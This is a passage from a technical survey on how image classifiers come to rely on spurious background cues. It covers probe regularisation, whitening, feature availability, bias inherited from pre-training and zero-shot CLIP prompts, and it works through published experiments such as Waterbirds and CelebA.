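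In this model, the effective penalty is the squared size of the extra coordinates divided by the number of images. If the minority share stays at 5%, the classifier needs more than about 415 images to classify new minority images correctly. Real embeddings can't give thousands of images a separate coordinate each, but they can partly produce the same effect. Bombari and Mondelli found a related effect in very wide networks with a fixed random first layer. Even without a penalty, such a network makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with one.

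### Whitening the embedding

Equalising the variance should reduce any advantage that high variance gives the background. Whitening does this by centring the embeddings, removing the correlations between their numbers and rescaling them so that the variance is 1 in every direction. In the two-input example, ridge regression with a penalty of 1 on whitened inputs gives weights equivalent to 0.5 for shape and 0 for the background.

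Holstege and colleagues derived the general effect for probes with a logistic loss. Let s_k be the variance of the embedding along its k-th principal direction, and z_k the whitened coordinate, which is the original coordinate divided by √s_k. If a probe has weight w_k in the original coordinates, the weight v_k = √s_k · w_k gives the same score in the whitened ones. The penalty can then be written as

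‖w‖² = Σ_k v_k² / s_k

The penalty on an ordinary probe is therefore small for using high-variance directions and large for using low-variance ones. The same sum appears in the max-margin problem. Fitting the probe on whitened embeddings replaces this sum with Σ_k v_k², which penalizes all directions equally.

They also proved a result for artificial data with a core coordinate, a larger background coordinate and many noise coordinates. The first two each have random variation σ² around the value set by their cue. If the background agrees with the label in a share κ of the training images, let r = 2κ − 1 and ζ = 1 + σ². With many images and even more noise coordinates, the whitened max-margin classifier approaches these contributions to the score:

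core: (ζ − r²)/(ζ² − r²)  background: rσ²/(ζ² − r²)

The result no longer depends on the size of the background coordinate. For κ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1, the values used in the paper's simulations, the core cue contributes 0.97 and the background 0.02.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised a linear probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points. The embeddings came from a ResNet-50 that Holstege and colleagues had already fine-tuned on Waterbirds, so the result doesn't show how much whitening helps with a pre-trained encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned. Whitening also helped on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, where the label was blond hair and the spurious cue was gender. Results were similar with a vision transformer pre-trained without labels and then fine-tuned. Whitening can be applied without knowing what the spurious cue is.

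To check why it worked, they measured the variance of the embeddings along each classifier's weight vector. In the two-input example, this variance is 7.7 for the ridge solution and 1 for shape alone. On the real embeddings, ordinary probes pointed along high-variance directions, and probes fitted after whitening pointed along ones with much lower variance.

Variance affects the probe's behaviour but can't explain all of it. Standardising, which gives each number in the embedding a variance of 1 but keeps the correlations between numbers, also moved classifiers towards lower-variance directions. Yet on Waterbirds it left worst-group accuracy about ten points below that of untreated embeddings.

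### Where whitening fails

Whitening helps only if the spurious cue has high variance and the core cue has low variance. Whitening made no significant difference to worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the spurious cue is a negation word. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a simple cue, and that the classifier may sometimes need it to answer correctly. If the core cue had the higher variance, whitening would remove a helpful preference for it.

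A spurious cue can receive weight even without high variance. In the ridge example, the background coordinate of size 1 still had a weight of 0.28. In the CLIP embeddings of UrbanCars, the background and vehicle differences are about equal in size. The probe may then classify the minority images correctly by only a small margin.

Whitening also becomes unreliable when the embedding has about as many coordinates as there are training images. Some directions then have almost no measured variance, and rescaling them to variance 1 magnifies noise that the classifier can use to memorise labels. Plain whitening performed poorly for this reason in simulations with 1,000 images and about 1,000 noise coordinates. Holstege and colleagues therefore adjusted the estimated variances before rescaling, but this made no significant difference on the real benchmarks.

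A user who knows the spurious cue might instead try to delete its direction from the embedding. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares this with training the probe on altered examples that teach it to ignore the cue. On portraits labelled by hair colour, deleting one direction scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement, while training on altered examples scored 70.6. According to the paper, deletion does worse because large pre-trained models spread a concept over several redundant directions, so the probe can still detect the concept after one is removed.

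### Why easy features have more variance

So far the size of the background coordinate has been an assumption. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found that networks tend to give easy features more variance than hard ones, even when they learn both perfectly.

They trained small networks to compute two unrelated features from 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks computed both with perfect accuracy on new examples. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than half of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to *Representation biases* (2025), a later paper by the same group.

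Part of the reason is the order in which the network learns the features. Teaching it the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated. Frequency also mattered. Features present in 10% of the examples had less variance than equally difficult ones present in half.

The researchers then froze some of these networks and trained new classifiers on their embeddings, as in linear probing. The new label depended on both features, which predicted it equally well. The classifiers used the two features about equally when both were weak predictors, but relied much more on the easy one when both were strong. This preference must have come from the embedding, since the features were equally reliable.

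An encoder that learns scenes more easily than bird shapes could produce the same problem, but the easier feature doesn't always account for more of the variance in the embeddings. When Lampinen and colleagues trained ResNets to report the colour, texture and shape of single objects, shape accounted for the most variance, although the networks learned it most slowly. With three objects in each image and only two values per feature, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape. One has to measure an encoder's embeddings to know which cue they favour.

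### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. In the ridge example, shrinking the background coordinate lowered its availability without changing its predictivity.

To vary the two separately, they generated artificial data with a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s. Each has a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of yμ_c or yμ_s, where y is +1 or −1. Predictivity is the probability that the sign of the feature matches y, and it depends only on μ: a mean of 1.28 gives 90%, and 1.04 gives 85%. The model receives 100 numbers:

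x = α_s z_s u_s + α_c z_c u_c

Here u_s and u_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how much each feature is amplified. A second way to change availability is to pass a feature through layers of a random nonlinear network, so the model has to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it.

With predictivities of 90% and 85% and the correlation they chose between the features, even the best possible linear rule gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core feature. Hermann and colleagues therefore count only reliance beyond this level. They run each classifier on n = 900 points that cover all combinations of the two features, set ŷ to 1 when it predicts the positive class and 0 otherwise, and compute

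reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_s,i)| − |Σ ŷ_i sign(z_c,i)| )

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A model that used only the shortcut would have a reliance of +1, and one that used only the core feature would have −1.

When the shortcut and the core feature were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. If the shortcut was much larger than the core feature, they could rely more on it even when it was less predictive. Adding layers increased this bias, as did hiding the core feature behind more nonlinear layers.

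Linear networks showed little bias, while a network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units showed a clear one. The linear networks had 3,200 training examples for 100 inputs and minimised squared error, which is close to the case where the size of the inputs has no effect on an unpenalised regression. This may be why they didn't rely heavily on the larger cue, as the linear classifier in the ridge example did. A probe on a large embedding often has a penalty and far fewer images per input. Its inputs also come from a deep nonlinear encoder, which may already have made one cue much easier to use than the other.

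### Why nonlinear networks favour available features

Hermann and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the difference, using an approximation for very wide networks. Such networks learn roughly as if they were comparing each new input with the training examples through a fixed similarity function, the neural tangent kernel. For a linear network, this function is the dot product of the two inputs. For a ReLU network, it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between them.

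The researchers rescale one feature slightly and calculate how much the network's predictions change. In a linear network, rescaling either feature has the same effect, whatever their sizes. In a ReLU network, the difference between the shortcut's effect and the core feature's effect has the same sign as

α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²

The network's sensitivity to a feature therefore depends on the product of the feature's availability and predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network is more sensitive to the larger one. If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the network is more sensitive to the shortcut once it is about 1.28/1.04 ≈ 1.24 times as large as the core feature.

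This formula gives the direction of the bias but little information about its strength. The two effects first differ at the ninth derivative, so they are almost identical for small changes in scale. The proof assumes that the features vary little within each class, and it replaces the ReLU similarity function with a simpler curve. In several experiments, the shortcut was 32 or 64 times as large as the core feature.

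### Area, colour and detail

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers a larger area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square at random positions in each image, with the colour of each indicating the label. They trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to predict the label. The network relied more on the circle as the circle grew from one to five times the area of the square. At four times the area, the network was biased towards the circle even when the square's colour was the better predictor. The largest circle covered only about 4% of the image, so relative size mattered even when both objects were small.

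A natural background usually has a much greater advantage in area. A ResNet averages over a grid of positions to produce its final embedding. As a rough illustration, if a bird covers a quarter of the grid, the scene covers the rest, and each position responds equally strongly to what it shows, then the scene contributes three times as much as the bird, the same ratio as in the ridge example. Evidence for the scene is also repeated at many positions, and the scene's colour is even easier to extract because a single pixel can reveal it.

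Hermann and colleagues tested these ideas on Waterbirds. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights, kept the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background matched and fell sharply where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed much less. The researchers conclude that the background is more available than the bird, although availability here includes how hard it is to learn to recognise birds from about 1,200 training images.

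They then changed the backgrounds directly:

- They enlarged the bird, which left less room for the scene.
- They divided the image into nine squares, put the bird in the middle one and blanked out some of the others.
- They made the background grey, blurred its fine detail or covered it with noise.

All of these changes made the network rely more on the bird when bird and background conflicted, even though the background remained just as predictive. Heatmaps of the pixels that influenced the answer were consistent with this. A network trained on small birds relied mainly on the background, while one trained on large birds relied on the bird.

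The experiment closest to a linear probe used a frozen ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, with only a new final layer trained on the altered images. Background availability affected this classifier too. Freezing the encoder therefore doesn't remove the effect of area or colour, since both influence the embedding that the final layer receives. Hermann and colleagues report that pre-training seemed to help, perhaps because the encoder had learned to ignore some of the variation in the images.

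### How easy cues slow down harder ones

An easy cue can also delay the learning of a harder one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small networks on lists of bits. The label was a complicated function of some bits, and a spurious cue, which was a simpler function of other bits, matched the label in a fixed share of the examples. The networks generally took longer to learn the function that determined the label when the spurious cue was simpler. Increasing the share of matching examples had little effect up to a threshold, after which the delay increased sharply.

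The slowdown follows from the logistic loss, in which an example's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability the model gives to the wrong answer. At the start this probability is ½ for every example. Once the network has learned the spurious cue, it gives the wrong answer a probability of 1 − p in majority examples and p in minority ones. The average pull towards the core cue is then

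p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

The gradient toward the core cue is now 4p(1 − p) times its starting value, where p is the share of majority images. For p = 0.95 the factor is 0.19, so the network learns the core cue at about a fifth of its original speed. Minority images make up 5% of the data but supply half of the remaining gradient.

Learning the core cue doesn't make the network discard the spurious one. If the core cue contributes c to the score and the spurious cue contributes b, the average loss is proportional to

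p log(1 + e^−(c+b)) + (1 − p) log(1 + e^−(c−b))

With p = 0.95, this loss is lowest at b = 2.9 when c is 0, at b = 1.7 when c is 2, and at b = 1.5 when c is 5. The spurious cue keeps most of its influence at first because it raises confidence on 95% of the examples. The network gets minority examples right only once c exceeds about 1.8. In the experiments, strongly correlated spurious cues could still be read from the last hidden layer after long training. Weakly correlated cues, with p around 0.6, partly faded.

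Qiu and colleagues found that mostly separate groups of units learned the two cues, so last-layer retraining could reduce the weight on one group. They saw similar learning curves on Waterbirds and other image sets, but their explanation of the slowdown assumes this separation. Darbinyan and colleagues found no such division in DINOv2. The calculation of b still applies without separate units, because it only requires that the two contributions add up in the score.

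## What fine-tuning keeps from pre-training and what it changes

When fine-tuning also updates the encoder, a classifier can come to depend on the background in two ways. It can learn the dependence from downstream images in which background and label are correlated, as they are in the Waterbirds training set. It can also inherit the dependence from pre-training and keep it because nothing in the downstream images changes it. A user can find the correlation in the downstream data by counting how often each label appears with each background, but this count doesn't reveal an inherited dependence.

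### Weights that no downstream image changes

Suppose a linear classifier scores an image x as w · x. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights w₀ and lowers the squared error on the downstream images by gradient descent. For an image x_i with label y_i, the gradient of ½(w · x_i − y_i)² is

(w · x_i − y_i) x_i

This is a multiple of x_i, so every step adds some multiple of a downstream input to the weights. After any number of steps,

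w = w₀ + Σ_i a_i x_i

for some numbers a_i. If a direction v is at right angles to every downstream input, then v · x_i = 0 for all of them, and so v · w = v · w₀. The classifier responds to v exactly as it did before fine-tuning. A logistic loss changes only the number in front of x_i, so the conclusion is the same. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) give this argument in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, and they call the survival of a pre-trained model's bias "bias transfer".

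For example, take a pre-trained bird classifier with a weight of 1 on the background coordinate, which is +3 for water and −3 for land. The downstream photographs all have plain grey backgrounds, with a coordinate of 0. The shape coordinate is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 88% of the photographs, because some of the birds are blurred. The logistic loss is then lowest at a shape weight of 2, since 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.88. Fine-tuning moves the shape weight to 2 and leaves the background weight at 1. A clearly visible waterbird on land now scores

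2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1

and the classifier calls it a landbird. On grey backgrounds the same classifier is right 88% of the time, which is the best anyone could do with this shape coordinate, so held-out images from the downstream source give no hint of the problem.

If the downstream photographs instead showed both kinds of bird equally often on water and on land, a background weight of zero would minimize the loss, and gradient descent would eventually reach it. In principle, a small number of such photographs would be enough. But only photographs with a background change the background weight, so training takes longer when there are fewer of them.

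Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) prove a general version in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. When the logistic loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable step size ends at

w = w* + (the part of w₀ at right angles to all downstream inputs)

where w* depends only on the downstream data. A real cue will usually lie partly inside the space that the downstream inputs span and partly outside it. If v = v_in + v_out, the final response to the cue is w* · v_in + w₀ · v_out. The inherited part therefore shrinks as the cue comes to resemble things that do appear in the downstream images.

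### A yellow square on the dogs

Salman and colleagues tested whether deep networks behave in a similar way. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, left the labels alone, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They then adapted the network to several downstream datasets that contained no yellow squares. To measure dependence on the square, they took test images that the classifier got right, added the square, and counted how many it now got wrong:

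Pr[ prediction with the square ≠ y, given that the prediction without it = y ]

A square can also cause mistakes by covering part of the image, so they ran the same test on networks pre-trained on images without squares.

With a frozen encoder and a new final layer, the square caused more errors on every downstream dataset if it had also appeared in the pre-training images. The new layer started from random weights, so the dependence on the square must have come from the encoder. Presumably the encoder had learned to treat the square as evidence of a dog, and gave images containing it embeddings similar to those of dog images. Full fine-tuning reduced the effect but did not remove it.

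Adding the square to more of the dog images made the original ImageNet classifier more sensitive to it. The downstream classifiers showed no such trend, but they depended on the square even when only a small share of the pre-training images had one. The strength of a correlation in the pre-training data may therefore be a poor guide to how much a downstream classifier will depend on it.

In another experiment, the researchers added squares evenly across the classes of the downstream dataset, so the square no longer predicted the class. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the model's dependence on the square, but training only the final layer did not fully remove it.

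ResNet-18 may be unusually prone to this dependence. Salman and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with other standard architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The dependence carried over from every frozen encoder, but under full fine-tuning, all the other architectures seemed to resist it better than ResNet-18 did.

### People, faces and fences

The yellow square in the corner is an artificial cue, so Salman and colleagues also tested cues that occur naturally. They selected everyday photographs from COCO in which dogs appeared with people and cats did not. A network trained on these photographs was more likely to predict "dog" when a person was present. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none with people. The resulting classifier was still highly sensitive to the presence of people, whether they had frozen the encoder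 or trained every layer.

This is close to the linear example, because the downstream pictures contained no people. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at each step, could in principle gradually remove an unused dependence, but with the settings in this experiment it would have shrunk an otherwise unchanged weight by less than 0.1%.

The next experiment used CelebA portraits, with age as the label and gender as the spurious cue. In the pre-training set, 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. Salman and colleagues then adapted the network to three downstream sets of 10,000 portraits, each with equal numbers of old and young faces within each gender. The sets were 100%, 80% and 50% women. On all three, the network still depended more on gender than networks pre-trained on balanced data did, whether its encoder was frozen or fully fine-tuned.

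The half-and-half result is the hardest to explain with the linear account. Men and women were both present, gender did not predict age, and every layer could change, so the dependence should have gone to zero. One possible reason is that fine-tuning took only about 200 steps (20 passes through 10,000 portraits in batches of 1,024). The theorem describes the solution that gradient descent converges to, and a user may stop training long before it gets there.

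Finally, Salman and colleagues looked for dependences that ordinary ImageNet training had already produced. Overlaying a chain-like pattern on a picture tends to make an ImageNet classifier predict "chain-link fence", and adding a round yellow shape tends to make it predict "tennis ball". CIFAR-10 has neither class, but when the researchers overlaid the patterns on CIFAR-10 test images, the predictions of classifiers adapted from ImageNet shifted heavily towards particular classes. Classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from random weights spread their predictions almost evenly across the classes. The fence pattern had the same effect on classifiers of birds, flowers, food and scenes as on the adapted CIFAR-10 classifiers.

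| Cue linked to a label in pre-training | Downstream training images | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square | No squares | Dependence remains | Remains, but weaker |
| Yellow square | Squares spread evenly over classes | Partly remains | Removed |
| People | No people | Remains | Remains |
| Gender | Women only | Remains | Remains |
| Gender | Men and women equally, at both ages | Remains | Remains |
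| Fence pattern, yellow disc | Ordinary CIFAR-10 | Remains | Remains |

An overlaid fence is a crude substitute for a real one behind an animal, and none of these experiments changed a natural background. But they do show that a classifier can pick up a dependence from pre-training even when its own training data contain no trace of that dependence.

### Leaving the cue out

A user who knows about an inherited cue might try fine-tuning on images without it. *Eliminating Spurious Correlations from Pre-trained Models via Data Mixing* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves that this cannot work in a linear model, for the reason given above. If the cue appears equally in all classes of the fine-tuning images, its weight goes to zero.

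They checked this with a ResNet-18 that had learned to put tigers and tulips in one class and leopards and tractors in another. After they fine-tuned it for 400 passes on tigers and leopards alone, it still classified about 80% of tulips correctly. But when they replaced half of the image with half a tulip in some of the tiger and leopard pictures, accuracy on tulips fell, eventually to the level of guessing. Accuracy on tractors stayed fairly high, so the network had not simply forgotten everything from its earlier training.

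They also worked with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, a kind of training that is prone to spurious cues. It recognised most cigarette lighters with a flame and few without one. It was also much better at recognising Rhodesian ridgebacks, a breed of dog, when they wore a collar. Xue and colleagues compared fine-tuning on images without the cue with a method that blends pictures showing the cue into pictures from every class:

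| Fine-tuning | Lighters without flame | Lighters with flame | Ridgebacks without collar | Ridgebacks with collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 76.9% | 27.4% | 70.2% |
| Images without the cue | 26.4% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 66.8% |
| Cue blended into all classes | 30.3% | 61.2% | 38.2% | 72.0% |

For collars, the gap stayed at about 43 points when the cue was left out. For flames, it shrank from 63 points to 17, which could not happen in the linear case. Most of that change came from lower accuracy on lighters with flames. A deep network uses the same weights for many things, so training on pictures without flames can still change its response to flames, though not necessarily in a useful way. The automatic filter for flames may also have missed some.

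Blending the cue into images of every class gave the highest accuracy on images that lacked it. To make a classifier ignore water, one should therefore show it both kinds of bird on water. Showing it birds on plain backgrounds may not reduce its reliance on water.

### Inherited and new cues together

*LEVI* (Roh, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends this result to downstream data that contain a spurious cue of their own. In its example, most ducks in the fine-tuning images are white, so a duck classifier learns to rely on whiteness. The pre-trained model already responds to backgrounds. If that response is orthogonal to the downstream images, fine-tuning doesn't change it, and the final classifier depends on both whiteness and background.

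A classifier may get an image right when one cue is misleading but fail when two are. Suppose a duck classifier has weights of 2 for a duck's shape, 1.5 for whiteness and 1 for a pond, where each feature is +1 if present and −1 if absent, and a positive total means "duck". A white duck on grass scores 2 + 1.5 − 1 = 2.5, and a brown duck on a pond scores 2 − 1.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the classifier recognises both. A brown duck on grass scores 2 − 1.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the classifier misses it. Testing colour and background separately would not reveal this error.

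A fine-tuned model can therefore do worse on unfamiliar data than either the pre-trained model or one trained from scratch, since each of those has only one set of spurious cues. Roh and colleagues found this in a language model that predicted product ratings. On new types of product, its error was 2.03 after full fine-tuning, 1.76 with a linear probe and 1.49 when trained from scratch.

Roh and colleagues' vision results are mixed. They fine-tuned a vision transformer on sketches of ImageNet classes and tested it on other versions of ImageNet. Full fine-tuning did better than a linear probe on new sketches (83.1% against 66.5%) but worse on the other versions (21.6% against 31.5%). On retinal photographs, where the test images had lower resolution than the training images, full fine-tuning did better than the probe (74.2% against 71.2%). They suggest that ImageNet features suit sketches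 of ImageNet classes but lack much of what a retinal diagnosis needs. Neither test isolates a spurious cue or includes a transformer trained from scratch, so the evidence that the two sources combine in vision models is still limited.

*Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (Yang, Huang and Wei, 2023) gives an example that is closer to an inherited background cue. Yang and colleagues masked a photograph from CUB so that only the bird's head and tail were visible. A fine-tuned model, a linear probe and a model trained from scratch all classified the species correctly. When the researchers uncovered one more patch, which showed a bird feeder, the fine-tuned model and the linear probe changed to a wrong answer, but the model trained from scratch did not. The researchers attribute the error to another kind of bird that appears with feeders in the pre-training images.

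They also report that the model trained from scratch was right and the fine-tuned one was wrong on 3.08% of the CUB test images. Any two networks disagree on some images, so inherited cues probably account for only part of that figure.

Pre-training can also mislead a classifier by leaving a core cue undeveloped. ImageNet has broad classes, so a network can do well on it without learning the fine markings on a bird's neck. When Yang and colleagues searched for images similar to the neck and tail of a dark-necked bird, the five closest matches had colourful necks, both before and after fine-tuning. A classifier with poor information about the neck has to rely on other cues. The linear account omits this problem because it assumes the shape coordinate is available from the start.

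### Overwriting an inherited bias

*Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023) also finds that fine-tuned models can inherit biases from pre-training, but that modest changes to the fine-tuning data often correct them.

They first trained a ResNet-50 to tell men from women in CelebA, which gave it a strong gender feature. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They fine-tuned all layers of each network on 1,024 portraits to recognise one of 11 other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is the share of people without the attribute whom the classifier labels as having it.

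For four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eye bags), the network with the gender feature ended up more biased than any of the others. It was more likely to inherit bias when the attribute was more strongly linked to gender in the fine-tuning data, and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute, a difference close to what Hermann and colleagues call availability. With more fine-tuning images, the gap between the gender network and its comparison network disappeared, at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

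Next, Wang and Russakovsky changed the fine-tuning data. In one test, they fine-tuned MoCo, an encoder pre-trained by contrastive learning, to detect eye bags in a task where women made up 20% of the people with eye bags. They raised that share in the 1,024 fine-tuning portraits but didn't change the test set. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random person with eye bags above a random person without them.

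| Women among people with eye bags, in fine-tuning | AUC | False positive rate, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

Reweighting existing images instead of collecting new ones helped less. At 40%, the difference in false positive rates was still −0.17. In a test on chairs in COCO, using an encoder pre-trained on Places, raising the share of women from 20% to 40% reduced the difference from −0.024 to −0.002 and left the AUC at 0.84.

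These results are useful to someone building a classifier, but they don't isolate the bias inherited from pre-training. At a share of 20%, the fine-tuning data link eye bags with men, and much of the original −0.46 may come from that link. Raising the share weakens this correlation and may also weaken the one learned in pre-training. The comparison between the gender network and the others is better evidence of overwriting, because all the networks were fine-tuned on the same data and differ only in their pre-training.

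Wang and Russakovsky think their conclusions differ from those of Salman and colleagues because the latter froze layers. That explanation fits the experiment with evenly spread yellow squares, where only full fine-tuning removed the dependence, but not the balanced portraits, where the dependence survived full fine-tuning too. The training recipes may matter more, since Wang and Russakovsky searched for the best learning rates and penalties, while Salman and colleagues used one fixed recipe. The fine-tuning data also differed. Wang and Russakovsky always included both men and women, whereas several of the cues that Salman and colleagues studied never appeared in the downstream images.

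The composition of the fine-tuning data can also make up for objects that pre-training covered poorly. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned two networks to recognise household objects in Dollar Street, which contains photographs from homes around the world with very different incomes. The fine-tuning set had 128 images, 10% from Dollar Street and the rest from COCO. The network pre-trained on ImageNet had the correct object among its top five guesses 8.4% of the time, compared with 13.1% for one pre-trained on a more geographically varied collection. Raising the Dollar Street share to 20%, which added about 13 Dollar Street images, increased the ImageNet network's score to 21.7%.

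### What pre-training can repair

Cohen-Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training generally doesn't protect a classifier from correlations in the downstream data. In their theorem, pre-training affects only the weights outside the span of the downstream inputs. It can therefore help with images unlike any in the downstream training set, such as night-time photographs when all the training photographs show daylight, but not when familiar kinds of images appear in new proportions, such as when indoor dogs and outdoor cats are rare in training and later become common.

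Testing this on real networks requires a measure that doesn't rise merely because a model is more accurate overall. Among models trained from scratch, accuracy on shifted data usually rises along a straight line with accuracy on ordinary data, once both are suitably rescaled. Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds that line.

One study used four altered versions of ImageNet. In one, a colour tint matched the label during training but not in the test. In another, class frequencies differed between training and test. The other two introduced random tints or upside-down pictures only in the test. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP encoder and an encoder pre-trained with labels, each in three ways. Effective robustness was close to zero for the misleading tint and the changed frequencies, and substantial for the random tints and upside-down pictures. Varying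 the strength of the misleading correlation made no difference.

The pattern was similar for natural shifts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated 55 pre-trained models on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set that closely resembles ImageNet. The highest effective robustness was 1.8%, even though the largest model had a billion weights and had learned from two billion captioned images. Some models did much better on sketches of ImageNet classes, mainly on the sketches that looked least like ImageNet photographs.

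This seems to conflict with the Waterbirds results of Kirichenko and colleagues, where the pre-trained network did far better in the worst group than one trained from scratch. The results differ partly because effective robustness leaves out any gain that comes with better overall accuracy, and partly because the minority groups are tiny. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss an earlier argument that pre-training helps language models generalise from the few training examples that break a correlation, and they count this as a form of extrapolation. On Waterbirds, the network has to learn what waterbirds on land look like from 56 pictures. A pre-trained network can learn more from those 56 than an untrained one, even if it is just as prone to rely on the background.

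A larger pre-trained model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ImageNet encoders with between 3.4 million and 101 million weights. On Waterbirds and CelebA, larger encoders had better worst-group accuracy if the researchers balanced the classes suitably. Otherwise, using a larger encoder helped little or lowered worst-group accuracy.

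The best way to balance the classes depends on the dataset. On Waterbirds, discarding landbirds until the two classes were equal cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56 and lowered worst-group accuracy. The best result, 81.1%, came from discarding landbirds until they outnumbered waterbirds by two to one and then showing the waterbirds more often. On CelebA, discarding images worked best because the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and so lost no images.

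If pre-training helps with unfamiliar images and the downstream data determine the biases, a small, carefully made downstream set could be better than a large biased one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this with hair colour in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They took portraits of women and edited a copy of each to have the opposite hair colour, so that only the hair predicted the label. A CLIP encoder fine-tuned on 64 of these images had high accuracy and higher effective robustness than the same encoder fine-tuned on all of CelebA. The classifier also worked on men, although the 64 images included none. Networks trained from scratch on the edited portraits were also robust, but needed many more of them to reach similar accuracy.

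Few users can edit every image this precisely, but selecting from existing images may have some of the same effect. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* scores how hard the core and spurious features of each image are to learn, and uses the scores to pick a training set. Ordinary training on the selected images, as little as 10% of the original data, did better than specialised methods for removing bias.

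## Background reliance when a model classifies from text prompts

A zero-shot classifier uses no downstream training images, so a user who finds that it depends on the background can't fix this by rebalancing the training set.

### From a description to a score

The text encoder turns the user's description of class k into an embedding p_k, and the image encoder turns the photograph x into an embedding e(x) with equally many numbers. The program scales both to length 1, so that their dot product is their cosine similarity, and computes

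score_k = γ e(x) · p_k + b

The model predicts the class with the highest score. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) gives γ = 100 and b = 0 for CLIP, and γ = 117.3 and b = −12.9 for SigLIP, a similar model with a different training loss. Both constants are the same for every class, so they don't affect the prediction.

This is the formula for a linear probe, except that the weights γp_k come from the text encoder instead of from labelled images. The classifier therefore depends on the background if the embedding of a class description points partly towards background features.

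Pre-training can lead a model to rely on background when it classifies from text prompts. Most photographs with "polar bear" in the caption show snow. Training pulls the caption's embedding towards the embeddings of those photographs, including the part that represents snow, even if the caption doesn't mention snow.

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) analyses a simplified version of this training, with linear encoders and a linear contrastive loss, in which the weight a word gives to an image feature is proportional to their covariance across the training pairs. Suppose the words "waterbird" (+1) and "landbird" (−1) are equally common. The bird's shape feature always equals the word's value. The background feature is +2 for water and −2 for land, and it matches the word in 95% of pairs. The weight is then proportional to 1 for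 shape and to 2 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.8 for the background. An unpenalised regression would ignore the background because shape already determines the label, but the simplified loss makes no such correction because it weights each feature separately.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the background feature is large enough and nearly always matches the caption in training, a model that classifies from text prompts makes many errors when the two conflict. The proof uses a linear version of the contrastive loss, so they also tested the full loss by fine-tuning CLIP on images in which each object usually had a background of one colour. The captions named either the object alone or the object and the colour. Neither kind of caption made the model noticeably more robust than ordinary fine-tuning did.

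### A duck on land

In CLIP-type models, as Zaazou and Thomas found, an image embedding is roughly the sum of an object part and a scene part, so each cosine also splits into two contributions. Here is an example for a duck, with invented numbers:

| Description | From the duck | From land | Total on land | From water | Total on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a waterbird" | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
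| "a photo of a landbird" | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The duck favours "waterbird" by 0.03, and the scene favours "waterbird" by 0.05 on water and "landbird" by 0.05 on land. The two effects add up on water, so "waterbird" wins by 0.08, but they conflict on land, so "landbird" wins by 0.02.

CLIP models are less accurate on Waterbirds images when the background doesn't match the bird's usual habitat, even without training on that dataset. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water.

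Accuracy also depends on the wording of the descriptions. A small CLIP model reached 84.5% when Sahoo and colleagues used the names of the 200 bird species and pooled the species scores into the two classes, but only 70.6% when they used just "waterbird" and "landbird". Species names describe the birds more precisely, and they may also help because most of them don't contain the word "water" or "land".

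### CounterAnimal

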